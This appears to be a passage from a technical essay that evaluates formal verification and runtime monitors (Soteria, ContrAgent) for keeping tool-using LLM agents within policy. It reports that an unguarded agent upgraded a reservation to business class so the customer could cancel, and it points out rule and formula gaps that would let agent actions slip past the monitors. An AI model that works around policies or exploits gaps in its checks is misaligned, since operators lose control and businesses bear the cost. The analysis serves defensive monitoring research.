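If several arrows lead to the same stage, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". At step 4, $\Sigma$ consists of $\mathit{hrs} \le 24$ and the postconditions of the two earlier calls. It is the intermediate assertion of Hoare's composition rule, calculated forwards from the start, whereas Dijkstra calculated backwards from the goal.

Before each call, the known facts have to imply the tool's precondition $P_a$:

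$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P_a$$

The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and at least one guard must be true at each stage. For example, the guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" meet the second condition because one of them is always true.

To check the policy rules, the verifier adds auxiliary variables of the kind Owicki and Gries used: a step counter, a log of each tool's calls, and a map recording which tool results went into each variable. The map lets the verifier check a rule that a refund must be calculated from the reservation's record and not made up by the model. The logs must satisfy every policy rule wherever the plan can end. In the plan above, the log of cancellations has an entry but the log of flown-flight checks is empty, so the proof fails. The agent receives the failed rule and tries again, up to eight times.

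These formulas all describe the plan's variables, which are copies of what the tools returned. Suppose a plan reads the balance into a variable *bal*, continues only if *bal* is at least 80, and then pays 60 twice. If the payment tool requires $\mathit{bal} \ge 80$ and ensures only that it returns a confirmation number, $\Sigma$ still contains $\mathit{bal} \ge 80$ after the first payment, so the second payment also passes the check. A policy rule that requires a new balance lookup before every payment would fix this plan, as long as nobody else uses the account.

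### Sub-plans and the monitor

A customer who says "cancel my reservation and refund me" needs two procedures. Soteria keeps a library of verified *sub-plans* that a larger plan can call like tools. The contract of the cancellation sub-plan requires a valid reservation number and ensures that the reservation is cancelled, or unchanged if the rules don't permit cancellation. This guarantee alone doesn't justify a refund, so the larger plan has to check that the cancellation succeeded before calling the refund sub-plan.

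The proof of the larger plan uses the sub-plans' contracts but not their internal steps. In one comparison on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, against 38 of 60 without it. However, the larger proof cannot check a rule that connects calls in different sub-plans unless a contract states the necessary fact.

The run-time monitor has a record of both calls because it keeps the trace of the whole run. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor provisionally adds it to the trace and evaluates every relevant rule on the actual values. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and gives the agent the reason. After a call runs, the monitor checks the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if it is false, because the proofs relied on that postcondition. At the end of the run, it checks for required actions the agent has not taken, such as reading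 a file back after writing it.

The agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results determine which branches to follow. By default, the agent may depart from the plan, for instance to look up a second reservation that the customer mentioned. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan.

### What 100% conformance measures

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models. Two benchmarks simulate customer service for an airline and a shop, and the third, Toolathlon, contains long tasks with files and documents. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, a second language model that judges each call, and two run-time rule checkers. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent completed without breaking a rule, first for the best comparison system and then for Soteria.

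| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 → 60 | 20 → 35 | 2 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 → 62 | 39 → 46 | 2 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 → 70 | 32 → 56 | 5 → 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 → 88 | 46 → 90 | 12 → 19 |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, so its conformance was 100% everywhere. The other systems reached at most 93%, and one of them reached that figure on Toolathlon without completing any task within the rules.

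The gains in the table are large, but most come from single attempts. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 51% and the better rule checker 48%, a difference within the margin of error. Enforcing safety also still reduced task completion on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30% of the Toolathlon tasks when unguarded, counting runs that broke rules, and 19% under Soteria.

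It is also unclear how much the proofs contributed. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced Gemini 3 Flash's violations only from 27 to 24, because an agent can depart from a verified plan. Adding sub-plans reduced them to 22, and adding the monitor eliminated them. The experiment didn't test the monitor with unverified plans, which would have isolated the effect of the proofs.

The monitor enforces the same rules that the experiment scores, so the 100% follows from the design and is only as good as those rules. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand in a few hours per benchmark, for a final total of 98. They fixed some wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

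Rules that look correct can still have gaps. In one unguarded run, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that the customer would qualify to cancel it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their two cancellation rules would allow the cancellation if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and checked that no flight had been flown, because any business-class reservation qualifies, no matter when it became one.

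The refund rule also fails to prevent two identical refunds from relying on the same lookup, because it requires only that some earlier lookup of the reservation supplied the amount. This is another instance of the contraction rule of ordinary logic, which lets a premise be used more than once.

### Broken assumptions and broken guarantees

Xiao and colleagues do without a plan. Their system, ContrAgent, attaches assume-guarantee contracts to the trace of tool calls, in a temporal logic for runs that end. For example, a contract might allow refunds only after an approval and only up to $42:

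$$(\neg \mathit{refund}\ \mathrm{U}\ \mathit{approval})\ \wedge\ \Box(\mathit{refund} \Rightarrow \mathit{amount} \le 42)$$

As before, U means "until" and the box means "always". If the agent proposes a refund of $50 after the approval, the second half becomes false and ContrAgent blocks the call. Its monitors are security automata with counters for quantities such as the number of transfers. If a monitor rejects a call, it reverses that call's effect on the counters.

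A contract's assumption may cover only what the agent doesn't control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. One assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisations. ContrAgent reports a broken assumption if the service fails to do this and a broken guarantee if the agent refunds too much, so an operator knows whether to repair the service or the agent.

When ContrAgent scores a finished run, however, it doesn't count a contract against the agent if the contract's assumption failed at any point. An early overdraft can therefore go uncounted because the assumption failed later, which Abadi and Lamport's stricter definition of a contract rules out. The problem doesn't affect live use, because the monitor would block the overdraft when the agent proposed it.

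To show what memory adds, Xiao and colleagues constructed four runs that break a rule although each call in them is acceptable by itself. A checker without memory misses all four. One of the rules is that an agent that has read untrusted content needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The formula given for it, however, only forbids sending before the first confirmation. An agent could get a confirmation, read a malicious web page and then send, and the formula would still be true. A formula closer to the rule would be

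$$\Box\big(\mathit{read} \Rightarrow (\neg\mathit{send}\ \mathrm{U}\ \mathit{confirm}) \vee \Box\neg\mathit{send}\big)$$

This one requires a new confirmation after every such read.

Live tests used written procedures for seven kinds of organisation, including a bank and a hospital. An unguarded Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks and avoided 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, it completed 64% and avoided 94%. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and avoided 98%. On a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks avoided fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

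It did worse on 5,435 recorded runs that broke a rule, catching about 75% of them. Correcting the most influential of its tests by hand raised this by only 0.3 points, so most of the misses probably come from rules that the library lacks. For another benchmark, the library left out rules that depend on facts in the database, such as a minimum balance that no tool reports.

### A contract for one payment

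Neither system provides everything that the payment of 60 needs. The failures in the earlier sections suggest a contract with six fields. As before, the account holds 100 and must keep 20, and whoever spends from it needs credit. Let $c$ be the credit this payment can draw on and $O$ the credit that everyone else holds. The issuer of credits maintains

$$b \ \ge\ 20 + c + O$$

| Field | For a payment of 60 | What can go wrong without it |
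|---|---|---|
| Precondition | $c \ge 60$, and the invoice is approved | The payment starts from 40 and leaves −20 |
| Postcondition | The ledger has exactly one new debit of 60, to this supplier, under this payment's number | The next step knows only that "at least 20" remains, and cannot justify another payment |
| Frame | No other account, credit or invoice changes | The bank tops up the current account from savings that the agent had set aside for the rent |
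| Tolerated interference | Others may deposit, and may withdraw by spending their own credit | Another agent withdraws money after the check and before the payment |
| Budget consumed | 60 of the credit, leaving $c - 60$ | Two payments rely on the same reading of 100 |
| Validity | The approval counts until 12:05, or until the invoice changes | The supplier withdraws the invoice while the agent is still drafting the payment |

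The precondition mentions the credit instead of the balance, because $c \ge 60$ is stable when other agents withdraw money and $b \ge 80$ isn't. Together with the invariant, it also implies what the old precondition required:

$$b \ \ge\ 20 + c + O \ \ge\ 20 + 60 + 0 \ =\ 80$$

The postcondition mentions a ledger entry for a similar reason. "The balance is 60 lower than before" becomes false if a deposit of 10 arrives during the payment, but the entry remains as long as other components' frames prevent them from altering it. This payment's frame likewise protects other components' credits, so they don't have to re-check those credits when the payment runs.

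Spending the credit also protects against duplicate requests. If the network delivers the request twice, the first copy uses up the 60, leaving none for the second. This works only if the credit is tied to the payment's number. Otherwise, the second copy could use remaining credit meant for something else.

The interference and validity fields cover different kinds of change after the check. The interference field lists changes that leave the precondition true, so the payment can go ahead. The validity field limits how long an approval lasts, because other changes can make the precondition false. For example, a supplier can withdraw an invoice at any time, and dividing the credit doesn't prevent this. If the gatekeeper can reread the invoice in the same indivisible step as the payment, it can compare version numbers and needs no deadline. Evidence that it can't reread, such as a manager's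 approval by telephone, needs a deadline to limit its age, although the manager could still change her mind before then.

Schneider's point about clocks applies here too. A gatekeeper controls when a payment starts, so it can enforce "don't start after 12:05", but it can't make the bank finish by then. If the bank queues payments, it must also check the deadline, or the money may move after the approval has lapsed.

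Soteria's rules require a check before the action but not a recent one. If the agent calculates that a booking is 23 hours and 59 minutes old and then talks to the customer for five minutes, the plan still cancels it as less than 24 hours old. ContrAgent can measure the time since an event, but its formal model omits time. Neither system requires a tool's contract to list what the tool leaves unchanged. Budgets need types or ledgers like those Khan and others built, and the interference field works only if every other agent that uses the account cooperates.

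### Models that nobody can prove

All six fields rely on the bank behaving as the contract describes, and nobody has proved that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the more general objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately, even in principle. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan of $n$ proven steps should succeed with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The difficulty is then estimating $\epsilon$ for situations that may not have occurred before.

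They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. But such a system could plan with a model that no human can inspect, and an agent can overdraw an account without an accurate model. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The gatekeeper that approved the two payments relied on an assumption that nobody had written down, so nobody tested it.

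Engineers can monitor an assumption once it is explicit. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the conditions a car was designed for still hold. If they don't, a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions takes over. For tool calls, Soteria similarly checks each postcondition, and ContrAgent reports broken assumptions.

Monitoring detects some violations only after the damage is done. If the bank charges an unannounced fee and takes 61, Soteria can detect this from the result, but the 61 is already gone. Detection still limits the loss. Without monitoring, small errors add up, so the gatekeeper needs a reserve for every payment. If it checks the ledger after each payment and stops at the first discrepancy, it needs a reserve for only one error, provided that payments run one at a time.

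A monitor also depends on what the tools report. A payment tool could return a valid confirmation number for a payment that the bank never made, and a postcondition that requires only the number would still hold. Reading the ledger separately would expose this, but the gatekeeper then depends on the ledger being correct. This check helps if the ledger and the tool are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

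Other assumptions concern what might happen later. "Nobody can withdraw money without credit" may have held for a year only because nobody tried. A monitor can refute such an assumption but can't confirm it, so the gatekeeper needs other evidence, such as a proof about the bank's access controls or a contract with the bank.

When a monitor finds a broken assumption, the system needs a safe action to take next. Refusing all further payments protects the minimum balance under almost any model of the bank, but the rent then goes unpaid. A car on a motorway can't stop acting, and its backup system also needs a model of the road.
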